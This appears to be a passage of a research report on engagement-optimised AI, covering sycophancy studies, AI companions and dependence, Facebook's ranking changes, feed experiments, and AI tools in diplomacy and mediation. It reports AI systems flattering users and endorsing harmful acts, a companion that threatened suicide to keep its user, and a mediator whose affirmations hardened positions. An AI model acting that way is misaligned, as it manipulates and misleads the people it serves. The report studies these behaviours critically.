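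Prices only show what a vendor has reason to want. A vendor paid by the token might still train its model purely for accuracy.

### What agreeable answers do to people's judgement

The GPT-4o update was an extreme case of sycophancy, which is common in AI assistants. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They gave the models requests for advice, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and statements describing harmful acts. They then measured how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

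On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, which appears to be a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio. On requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time and the models' rate was 48 points higher. For the Reddit posts, Cheng and colleagues picked only cases in which the forum had ruled against the writer, so the human rate was zero. The models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. They also endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful acts, which included lying about when a document was sent and copying a supervisor's signature. Developers have since replaced many of these models, and the rates for newer ones may differ.

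Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which most people had judged them to be in the wrong, and read one reply. In the third they discussed a real dispute of their own with an AI system over eight turns. Half the participants in each experiment got answers that endorsed their behaviour, and the others got answers that disapproved of it. The figures show how the first group differed from the second:

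| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with a human or an AI named as the source | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Repair here means apologising, taking the initiative to improve things or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Seventy-five per cent of the messages from participants who had read disapproving answers contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50 per cent of those from participants who had read endorsements.

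Participants rated the answers that made them less conciliatory 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the source more, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to return to it with similar questions. Neither a warm tone nor naming a human as the source significantly changed the effect on judgement, although participants trusted advice more when they thought a person had written it. Labelling answers as AI-generated would therefore probably do little to protect users.

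The experiments measured what people said they would do after one exchange, and the effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment. There was no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval, so the results can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them reconsider. The experiments also don't establish the "dependence" in the paper's title, since Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would come back to the AI but did not test whether they could manage without it.

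### How often serious cases arise in ordinary use

Sharma and colleagues used AI models to screen and classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, rely on moral judgements the AI had made for them, or act in ways that didn't reflect their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

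Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or invented information, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer but more frequent than one in 10,000. If there were 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, the most common kind alone would occur 76,000 times a day.

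The rate depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software, which accounted for around 40 per cent of all use. Treaty work has something in common with both. Much of it is technical drafting, but officials also ask whether the other side is acting in good faith, which is similar to the questions about partners and relatives that caused most of the problems.

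The researchers also graded how far users relied on the AI. At the mild level people checked it out of habit, at the moderate level they had difficulty functioning without it, and at the severe level they could not get through the day without it. This is close to dependence, rather than just frequent use. Severe reliance appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. In about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the person had no working support from other people.

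In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. But ratings were well below average when the transcript showed that the user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had written and regretting it. Users who had come to believe something false still gave high ratings, probably because they did not know it was false.

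High user ratings for disempowering answers don't necessarily lead to training that encourages them. Sharma and colleagues took one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and had it pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts. The share of disempowering answers among its picks changed little as the number of options grew. Anthropic's other criteria seem to have offset users' preference for such answers without making the model select against them. At OpenAI, adding raw ratings to the reward had upset a similar balance.

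These results come from one company's product, and that company's own model classified the conversations. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person over months. Among conversations that users had rated, the share that were worrying rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

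### Liking, frequent use and dependence

Ratings measure whether people like an assistant and return rates measure how often they use it, but dependence appears only when they try to stop. Liking, use and dependence often go together. Among the young adults whom Milton and colleagues surveyed, frequency of use correlated with feeling dependent at 0.53, which is substantial, but many heavy users could still feel free to stop. Those who called themselves dependent mostly said they used chatbots to make life easier, and few used them much to manage their feelings.

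Controlled studies of dependence give mixed results. Fang and colleagues (2025), whose work Milton and colleagues review, ran a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open conversations with a chatbot. None of these conditions made a significant difference to loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who used the chatbot more did worse on these measures, but participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it for longer. Milton and colleagues also cite Chandra and colleagues (2025), who found that long-term use increased people's attachment to chatbots but left their relationships with other people largely intact.

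Companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, come closest to a product that works to keep its users. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and collected chat excerpts from most of them. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and escalated the relationship. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship.

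A companion that needs looking after gives its user a new reason to return, so this is the closest thing in current products to the racketeering in claim 2. The study cannot show how common such behaviour is, because Chen and Hiniker recruited some participants from people who had posted about their experiences online. It also does not show that training for engagement caused the behaviour, since a model imitating the romantic fiction in its training data might produce the same lines.

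People can also come to depend on an assistant that does nothing to keep them using it. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 people in the United States who used general assistants for emotional support, some for as long as six months. Most had started with practical tasks such as work assignments and drifted into personal matters without noticing. They valued having someone to talk to at any hour without being judged. One could not afford $200 for therapy, while a chatbot subscription costs about $20 a month. Several worried about relying on the chatbot but kept using it because the alternatives were too expensive, too slow or unavailable.

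This route to dependence matters more for governments than companion apps do. A small foreign ministry that cannot afford enough treaty lawyers, like a person who cannot afford a therapist, might come to depend on an AI tool even if the tool is perfectly honest.

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and cut off access to GPT-4o at the same time. Platformer called the reaction the largest user backlash in the company's history, and OpenAI restored access to older models within about a week. The protest shows that many people were strongly attached to GPT-4o. It is weaker evidence of dependence, because users still had a newer model that was better at many tasks, and nobody measured how many of them could not get by with it.

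OpenAI would reply to much of this that people return to what helps them. Someone who gets a clear explanation of one blood test will bring the next one too. A person may depend on an assistant and be better off for it, as a villager may be with a car. Vecchione and colleagues' participants described real benefits. Selecting for return visits would be ethically sound if people returned only when the product had helped them.

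Return rates also rise for bad reasons. Participants in the *Science* study were more eager to return to the AI that had left them less willing to apologise, so an A/B test between the two versions would probably have favoured the more harmful one. Users do give low ratings when they notice harm, as people who regretted their messages did. Return rates are therefore a fair guide to value when mistakes come to light quickly, as with a wrong train time, but not when the harm takes years to appear or falls on somebody else, both of which can happen with a badly drafted treaty.

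### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to regulate dependence on chatbots, mainly to protect individuals. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. The law excludes software that organisations use only for purposes such as customer service, internal research or productivity, so it almost certainly would not cover a negotiation tool.

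China's rules on human-like AI services came into force on 15 July 2026. The draft published by the country's internet regulator in December 2025 went further than California's law, because it told providers not to make users' dependence a design goal. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave. The South China Morning Post reported in July, before the rules applied, that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised human-like agents in response. But the rules cover services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally, and a tool for treaty work doesn't need to do either. A ministry that wanted similar protection would have to write it into its contract, for example by requiring the vendor to disclose which metrics it uses to choose between versions of its assistant.

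## What engagement-ranked social media did to parties and governments

Social media feeds are the longest-running real case of AI optimised for engagement. In 2019, political parties in several European countries told Facebook that a change in how it ranked posts had made them more negative. Their accounts resemble the central idea of the Corrupt Mediator, in which a product optimised for engagement changes how political institutions behave. Experiments on users have had more mixed results.

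### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a social media app, the system gathers posts that it could show, mostly from friends, groups and accounts the person follows. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that this person will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The company gives each action a weight. The system multiplies each probability by its weight, adds up the results and puts the post with the highest total first:

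score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here p₁ might be the probability of a like and w₁ the weight of a like. Milli, Carroll and colleagues report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) that Twitter's formula in April 2023 used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

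The probabilities come from data, but people choose the weights, and a change of weights can reverse the order of two posts. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report on leaked documents, give the points that Facebook used from 2018. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30. Facebook used the points to measure its success and arranged the feed to raise the total, with further multipliers for friends, group members and strangers. The table leaves out the multipliers and applies the points to two posts by the same party, with invented probabilities:

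| | Plan for a new hospital | Attack on an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of an emoji reaction | 0.5% | 3% |
| Chance of a significant comment | 0.2% | 2% |
| Score if every action earns 1 point | 0.107 | 0.09 |
| Score with 1, 5 and 30 points | 0.185 | 0.79 |

The hospital plan ranks first if all the weights are equal. Under Facebook's points, the attack scores more than four times as high, even though fewer than half as many people would like it. A comment calling the attack a disgrace adds as much to its score as one praising it.

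Facebook also ranked a post higher if its system predicted that the post would attract comments and shares down a chain of reshares. This rewarded engagement beyond the first reader, much as the later terms of J reward a mediator for use beyond the first month.

### Facebook's change of weights in 2018

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced in January 2018 that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. According to internal memos, another reason was that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using the site. In tests that August, time spent was down, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved.

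A team of Facebook researchers described the political effects in an internal report of April 2019. One Polish party's social media managers estimated that the change to Facebook's ranking had raised the negative share of their posts from half to 80 per cent. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed to avoid such attacks where they could, but "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. According to Hagey and Horwitz, some European parties also said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. Shifts in policy are more serious than a change of tone, because a party that wins office may have to govern on those positions.

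Stars and Stripes (2021), carrying a Washington Post report on the same documents, adds that mainstream parties in several countries blamed the ranking for the outsize influence of radical parties. In Poland, the governing Law and Justice party and the opposition Civic Platform both called the country's polarisation unsustainable. The far-right Confederation party complained less. Its head of social media called the ranking a "hate algorithm" but gave Facebook about 70 per cent of the credit for the party's entry into parliament.

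All this evidence comes from people with a stake in the matter. Facebook had no comparison group of parties still working under the old weights, and politicians may prefer to blame a platform for their own choices. Their account is more credible because admitting to having become more negative is unflattering, and because rival parties in different countries made the same complaint. The chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed also made it, writing to Facebook in autumn 2018 that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

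Outside data suggest that the reward for negativity rose after 2018, but not that the official pages of Poland's two largest parties responded to it. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, analysed Polish parties' posts for the Washington Post. He found that a mixture of positive and negative posts did well before 2018, while negative posts were more likely to be shared widely afterwards. But Civic Platform had already become more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and Law and Justice's main page became more positive after 2018. Batorski could study only official pages, and much of the political fighting took place elsewhere.

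Other figures from the period are even harder to interpret. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before Facebook changed its weights. Nieman Lab reported that about 14 months after the change, divisive topics had risen and angry reactions dominated many pages, but conceded that this might have happened without the change. In the United States, researchers found that local Republican parties had gained on Facebook in 2018. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* quotes one of them, Kevin Reuning, acknowledging that they could not identify the cause without seeing the algorithm. Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the findings implausible, saying the change had reduced public content, including posts by parties.

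Facebook said in its defence that a ranking change could not be the source of the world's divisions, because partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. This is a good answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but it does not address the parties' narrower complaint about which posts the ranking rewarded.

In spring 2020, Facebook reduced the boost it gave posts that were expected to draw engagement as people reshared them, but only for posts about civic and health matters. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, proposed extending the reduction to other content. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it substantially reduced the interaction that Facebook was trying to raise. Facebook also lowered the weight of the angry emoji in stages, from 5 to zero by October 2020. In Critch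 and Russell's taxonomy, the 2018 change began as Type 3 (worse than expected) and moved towards Type 4 (wilful indifference) as managers who knew of the side effects weighed them against engagement.

### Experiments on Twitter and X

The parties' complaint depends on engagement ranking favouring hostile posts, which researchers can test directly. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then judged these tweets in random order.

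The study found the ranked tweets more partisan and more hostile to the other political side than those in the chronological feed, by 0.24 standard deviations in each case. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary; researchers usually call a gap of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.) Among political tweets, the ranked ones expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Ranked tweets also left people feeling slightly worse about the other side. Users valued the political tweets that the ranking chose less than those in the chronological feed.

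Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed built from the tweets that users said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. If an AI mediator were trained on what each delegation says it wants, each side might similarly hear less criticism of itself and less of the other's case.

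The audit recorded reactions to single tweets. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether hostile posts change how people feel over a longer period by reordering people's feeds on X during the 2024 US election campaign. They used a browser extension and a language model to check posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A political post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. After three days with unchanged feeds, some participants had hostile posts moved far down their feeds for a week, while others had extra ones inserted. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study.

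Participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 points colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American partisan feeling, but both estimates are only just distinguishable from zero, and nobody measured how long the effect lasted. The later journal version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reports no detectable difference between supporters of the two parties.

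The experiment shows that hostile posts can make people more hostile, but it doesn't show that ranking by engagement is why people see them. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, and moving them in the feed made no measurable difference to how often people opened X or how long they stayed. But political posts as a group got more engagement than other posts, so an engagement-ranked feed may show people more hostility by showing them more politics. If moving hostile posts down really reduces engagement so little, a company could make its feed less divisive without losing much business.

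A third experiment tested the ranking algorithm X was actually using. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among the roughly 1,200 who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no significant effect on party loyalty or feelings about the two parties. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on any political measure.

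Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, some users followed them, and the activists' posts would keep arriving after the ranking was turned off. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of engagement optimisation, because X's formula may also reflect its owner's preferences.

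### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

In the largest experiments, however, changing the feed did not detectably change political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, Meta and independent academics moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram from the ranked feed to a chronological one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Gauthier and colleagues describe the effect on polarisation and political attitudes as undetectable. Other experiments in the same collaboration reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources, and these did not change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media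 polarizes us overblown?*. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the results show the limits of trying to reduce polarisation by changing feeds.

These results are evidence against the idea that removing engagement ranking would quickly calm voters, but weaker evidence against the Polish and Spanish parties' account. If the X result holds for Facebook, years of ranking could have shaped users' views and the accounts they followed before the experiment began. The experiments also changed what some users saw without changing anyone's incentives to write. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking can affect attitudes indirectly, by rewarding some kinds of content so that people produce more of it. If parties had already learned to write attacks, users would still see those attacks in a chronological feed. Testing this would require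 changing the ranking for a whole country and comparing what its parties write with what parties in similar countries write.

### Mobile internet and confidence in government

The broadest evidence on governments is about internet access. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combines surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries with maps of where 3G, the first mobile network fast enough for easy browsing and video, arrived between 2008 and 2017. It compares regions of the same country that got coverage at different times. As a check, it uses how often lightning strikes each region, because lightning makes networks more expensive to run and so delays their expansion.

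The average 3G expansion gave 39 per cent of a region's population access and lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from a mean of 51 per cent. In Europe, where coverage grew more, the governing party's vote share fell by 4.7 points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists gained 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing.

The study cannot separate the effect of ranked feeds from that of everything else 3G brought, including news sites, private messages and video. Much of the effect seems to come from people learning the truth about their governments. Confidence fell only where the internet was uncensored, and in the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, approval of the government rose. Guriev and colleagues add that better information cannot fully explain the populists' gains, since other opposition parties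 should have benefited too. Lower confidence in a government also doesn't necessarily mean lower state capacity, since a government that loses votes because people have discovered its corruption may be replaced by a more competent one.

### Attitudes to other countries

Most of this research measures Americans' views of the two main American parties, so it provides little evidence about relations between states. The X experiment is an exception because it included questions about the war in Ukraine. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made users 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their opinions about the war also moved towards the Kremlin's position, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure.

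So a feed can change what people think about a foreign war within weeks. The result doesn't show that engagement ranking makes people hostile to foreigners in general. Aid to Ukraine was a partisan issue in the United States, and opinions may have shifted because participants saw more conservative posts. Participants also became more favourable to one foreign government's position as they became less favourable to another's leader. The experiment didn't test whether such changes in opinion affect what governments do.

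### How far the comparison with a treaty mediator goes

No Polish party could easily give up attacks alone, because it risked leaving the wider audience to its rivals. Razem, a left-wing party, tried to widen its reach with short videos and posts in groups, with little success. Anna Sikora, who ran its social media, told the Washington Post that without "blood" a post was likely to reach only people already in the party's circle. The governments in the Corrupt Mediator story were in a similar position, since a ministry would find it hard to leave the mediator alone if neighbouring states all negotiated through it.

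Officials could also adapt to an AI mediator as the parties adapted to Facebook. Facebook's software distributed posts according to a formula. People whose jobs depended on reach worked out which posts it spread most widely, and they wrote the attacks themselves. If a mediator gave priority to the disputes that generated the most sessions, officials who wanted quick attention for a fishing quota would learn to keep the quota contentious, even if the mediator never drafted a vague clause.

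Anger is less likely to carry over from social media to AI negotiation tools. People can close a social media app at any moment, and anger is one way to keep them using it. Officials open a negotiation tool because they have a treaty to settle, and they would probably complain if it showed them insults from the other delegation. An AI mediator optimised for engagement would get more of it from quick, temporary fixes than from anger. It would also have more control over the outcome than a social media feed does, because it could draft the text as well as choose what people see.

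Facebook also differs from a mediator in who pays for it. Its nearly three billion users paid nothing, and advertisers supplied almost all of its $86 billion revenue in 2020. Parties that disliked the ranking could complain to the company's researchers, but they had no contract to enforce, and the Polish parties had to infer Facebook's weights from how their own posts performed. A mediator's clients would be a few governments, whose contracts could entitle them to know what the vendor rewards.

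## How governments use AI in negotiation and mediation

Diplomats use AI to prepare for talks and draft documents, but there is no public record of governments letting an AI system mediate a treaty between them. Most tools in use help one side at a time. Systems that look for terms acceptable to several parties exist mainly as experiments, with students or ordinary citizens taking the place of states.

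### What AI can do at each stage

Before a negotiation starts, officials work out what each side wants and what its domestic politics will allow. Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025) says AI can already help them by analysing video of UN Security Council debates and simulating negotiations. During drafting, a model can write clauses or check existing ones for vague wording. To find compromises, the system needs information about both sides so that it can predict which terms each would accept. After the parties sign an agreement, software can compare satellite images and field reports with what they promised.

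In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) propose testing AI separately at each stage. They would test how a tool for reviewing draft clauses handles ambiguity and tracks obligations, and whether a monitoring tool's judgements stay consistent over time.

A tool's influence also depends on the stage at which it is used. A tool that helps one delegation prepare can mislead that delegation, but the other side's officials will still read the text for themselves. A tool that finds compromises has more influence because it affects which options both delegations consider. The Corrupt Mediator concerns this later stage, while most uses that governments have described are in preparation and drafting.

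### Preparation and drafting

The best-documented diplomatic AI tool is StateChat, the US State Department's internal chatbot, which dates from 2024. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, the fund gave the department $18.2 million for generative AI, mainly to save diplomats time on research and on writing cables (formal reports from their posts). StateChat can draw on internal cables and other sensitive but unclassified documents.

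IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook* (2026) summarises the department's own account of the project. By June 2026, StateChat had more than 62,000 users, and 98 per cent of US diplomatic posts had adopted it. In a department survey, 90 per cent of regular users said it saved them time. Those who disagreed mainly complained about poor answers and output that took longer to check than the task would have taken by hand. Some early enthusiasts had gradually stopped using it.

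Little of the US State Department's work with AI is negotiation itself. The Foreign Service Journal's *Leading from the Edge* (2026) describes a six-hour event at which ten teams of diplomats built training tools, including chatbots for practising negotiation. The department is also exploring AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps without a new instruction for each. In FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026), Amy Ritualo, the department's acting head of data and AI, says that agents might stress-test policies but will not make foreign-policy decisions.

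Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built his own AI assistant. In *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore* (Balakrishnan, 2026), he said he had been using it for about three months. He sends it questions by WhatsApp. It searches speeches and transcripts that he has selected, and a language model drafts briefs, speeches and answers to parliamentary questions. He puts only published material into it. He told the audience that a person in authority can delegate work but not accountability. He did not claim to use the assistant in negotiations.

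In the same speech he said, "I have not dared to switch it off." He explained that a new version of the underlying software had come out and the changeover was far from smooth, so he had left the old version running and installed the new one on a second computer. The remark sounds like dependence, but he may have been worried about breaking something that worked, rather than about doing his job without it. A Bloomberg columnist, writing in Mint, took the remark as a joke. Nobody has reported what happens to his work when the assistant is unavailable, which would be better evidence of whether he depends on it.

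Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's envoy for investment and economic cooperation, described how AI could help draft diplomatic agreements at a Moscow conference in November 2026, according to TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks*. He said a user could ask a model what an agreement might look like, then ask how the text could better reflect Russia's position and address its concerns. He called AI "a very important tool" for this.

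Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* notes that Dmitriev did not say whether he had prepared negotiations this way himself. Some coverage went further than he had, such as TSN's *Спецпосланник Путина раскрыл, как использует ИИ для соглашений и переговоров* (2026), whose headline means "Putin's special envoy revealed how he uses AI for agreements and negotiations". Dmitriev also had something to promote, since he said Russian models in particular could prepare "geopolitical breakthroughs". Russia, Ukraine and the United States had held talks in Abu Dhabi earlier that month, but nothing he said shows that AI was used in them.

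Even if Dmitriev does work this way, the tool he described helps only one side make its case. That role doesn't depend on both governments returning to the tool, and a Ukrainian or American negotiator would treat its output like any other Russian proposal.

### Looking for terms both sides could accept

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has built Strategic Headwinds, a program meant to help shape negotiations to end the war in Ukraine. According to KIOS's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, an NPR report from 2025, researchers trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's position to look for areas of agreement. The Pentagon's AI office funds the laboratory that built the program.

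UNIAN's *Модели ИИ могут помочь Украине и РФ заключить мирное соглашение*, a Russian-language summary of an article in The Economist, gives the number of peace agreements as 374. It reports that users enter their priorities, and the program drafts an agreement and rates how acceptable the main parties would find its provisions. Neither KIOS nor UNIAN reports that a delegation has used the program in actual talks.

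The acceptability ratings depend on what each side has said in public. As Pozniak and Sania point out, states deliberately misrepresent their preferences. A government that would give up a port for a security guarantee has good reason to deny this in public. The program could therefore rule out a deal that both sides would accept, or recommend one that neither will sign.

Models can also give answers that miss the subject entirely. Benjamin Jensen, who directs the CSIS laboratory, told NPR that when his team asked one system about deterrence in the Arctic, it produced speculation about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. He thinks training on treaties and diplomatic cables would correct such errors.

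Mark Freeman, who heads the Institute for Integrated Transitions in Spain, hopes AI will speed up peacemaking. He argues that quick framework agreements and limited ceasefires, which leave the details for later, often work better than long talks that try to settle everything. This makes a Corrupt Mediator hard to recognise, because a good ceasefire may look just like a quick patch on the day of signing, and an agreement with gaps may be the right choice while people are dying. An observer would have to wait to see whether the parties filled the gaps or kept quarrelling over them.

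In late 2020, the United Nations used an AI platform called Remesh in Libya's peace process to gather and analyse the views of thousands of Libyans after years of civil war. The Mint column notes that Remesh worked on basic mobile phones and supported local dialects, so it may have reached people whom ordinary consultations would have missed. The UN used it to consult the public, and the column does not describe it as proposing terms to the warring parties.

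### How an AI mediator works

The Habermas Machine (Tessler et al., 2024) was an early attempt to use AI to mediate between people who disagree about social and political questions. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) summarises its method. A language model writes several candidate statements for the group. A personalised reward model then predicts how far each participant would favour each statement, and the system uses these predictions to rank them.

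Suppose a system of this kind mediated a fishing dispute. One candidate statement sets an annual quota of 40,000 tonnes, and the system predicts that the two delegations would rate it 7 and 5 out of 10. Another promises "fair and sustainable access", with a predicted rating of 8 from each. The vague statement ranks first, whether the system uses the average rating or the lower of the two. The ranking reflects the risk that the two coastguards will later disagree about what "fair" means only if the delegations would consider that risk when rating the statements. Experienced negotiators might do so and prefer the quota, in which case accurate predictions of their ratings would put the quota first.

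Bergen and Kraus's own system does a narrower job. Human mediators often meet each party alone before bringing them together, to find out what that party wants and to prepare them for the discussion. Many mediators skip this step. In a survey that Bergen and Kraus cite, 34 per cent left out substantive conversations before the first session in civil cases, and 61 per cent did so in family cases. The new system holds the private meeting by text or voice, using four modules built on GPT-4o:

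1. A prediction module reads the conversation and estimates 11 things about the person, such as their priorities, their mood and how competitive they are.
2. A dialogue module uses those estimates to write the next message. It works through eight phases, which include exploring preferences, discussing trade-offs and considering the other side's view.
3. A critic module reads each message before the person does and can send it back, for example because it asks two questions at once.
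4. When the conversation is over, a summary module writes a report for the human mediator on the person's interests and on what the joint session should cover.

The system talks to one party and has no information about what the others have said, so it cannot identify trades that require knowing both sides' preferences. Bergen and Kraus leave that task to the human mediator.

Researchers compared an AI mediator with professional mediators in a test with 38 students, each of whom played a person in a dispute with two fictional flatmates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty students talked to the AI system for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional mediator. On a five-point scale, students' trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 2.80 before the conversation to 3.47 after it with the AI, and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the human. Their confidence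 in an outcome that was good for everyone also rose in both groups. The AI system was better at working out what the students wanted, with an error 36 per cent smaller than the human mediators'.

But the AI system flattered people. Its messages contained affirming content 36.6 per cent of the time, compared with 18.9 per cent for the human mediators. After talking to it, students rated the disputed issues slightly more important than before, by an average of 0.20 points, while those who had talked to a human rated them 0.36 points less important. Bergen and Kraus read this as a sign that the AI had hardened people's positions, when preparation is meant to soften them. The critic module had sent back only 2.6 per cent of messages, because each affirming remark seemed acceptable by itself.

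Bergen and Kraus then rewrote the instructions so that the system would challenge vague answers and ask what the student would do if a flatmate saw things completely differently. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8 per cent. Flattery of this kind is therefore fairly easy to reduce once developers measure it. Bergen and Kraus do not report importance ratings for the second group, so it is unclear whether the hardening also disappeared.

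Which version a developer would choose depends on the measure they use. Trust rose by 0.67 points with the flattering version and 0.41 with the revised one, so a developer who selected for trust would have kept the flattering version. Students' confidence in their own negotiating rose more with the revised version, by 0.73 points compared with 0.34. With about 20 people in each group, either difference could be due to chance. The students also never negotiated with anyone, so nobody knows which version would have led to a better agreement.

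### Benchmarks of trade negotiation

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) is a benchmark, or standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, that tracks what happens to agreements after they are signed. Six invented countries bargain over tariffs and shares of each other's imports for five simulated years. A program checks each signed deal and carries it out within the limits of what exporters can supply. It then calculates each country's Economic Health Index from growth, inflation, unemployment, the trade balance and how far the country met its trade targets.

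A deal that suits two countries can also hurt a third. If an importing country promises one supplier 30 per cent of its purchases of a product, the other suppliers have to share the remaining 70 per cent.

Kong and colleagues compared five kinds of negotiator:

| Negotiator | Proposals accepted | Economic index | Trade targets met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 | 9.2% |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 | 28.4% |
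| Language model with instructions | 75% | 57.1 | 43.6% |
| The same, with memory of the current run | 80% | 60.2 | 54.8% |
| TACTIC, the researchers' own system | 85% | 68.8 | 71.3% |

They conclude that the rate of agreement is a poor proxy for the value of the agreements. The table supports this only in part. All three measures rank the negotiators in the same order, so someone who looked only at the agreement rate would still have picked the best one. But the agreement rate does not show how large the differences between them are. The ordinary language model got three-quarters of its proposals accepted but met fewer than half of its trade targets. Some of its agreements were too general for the program to carry out, and others promised goods that the exporter could not deliver.

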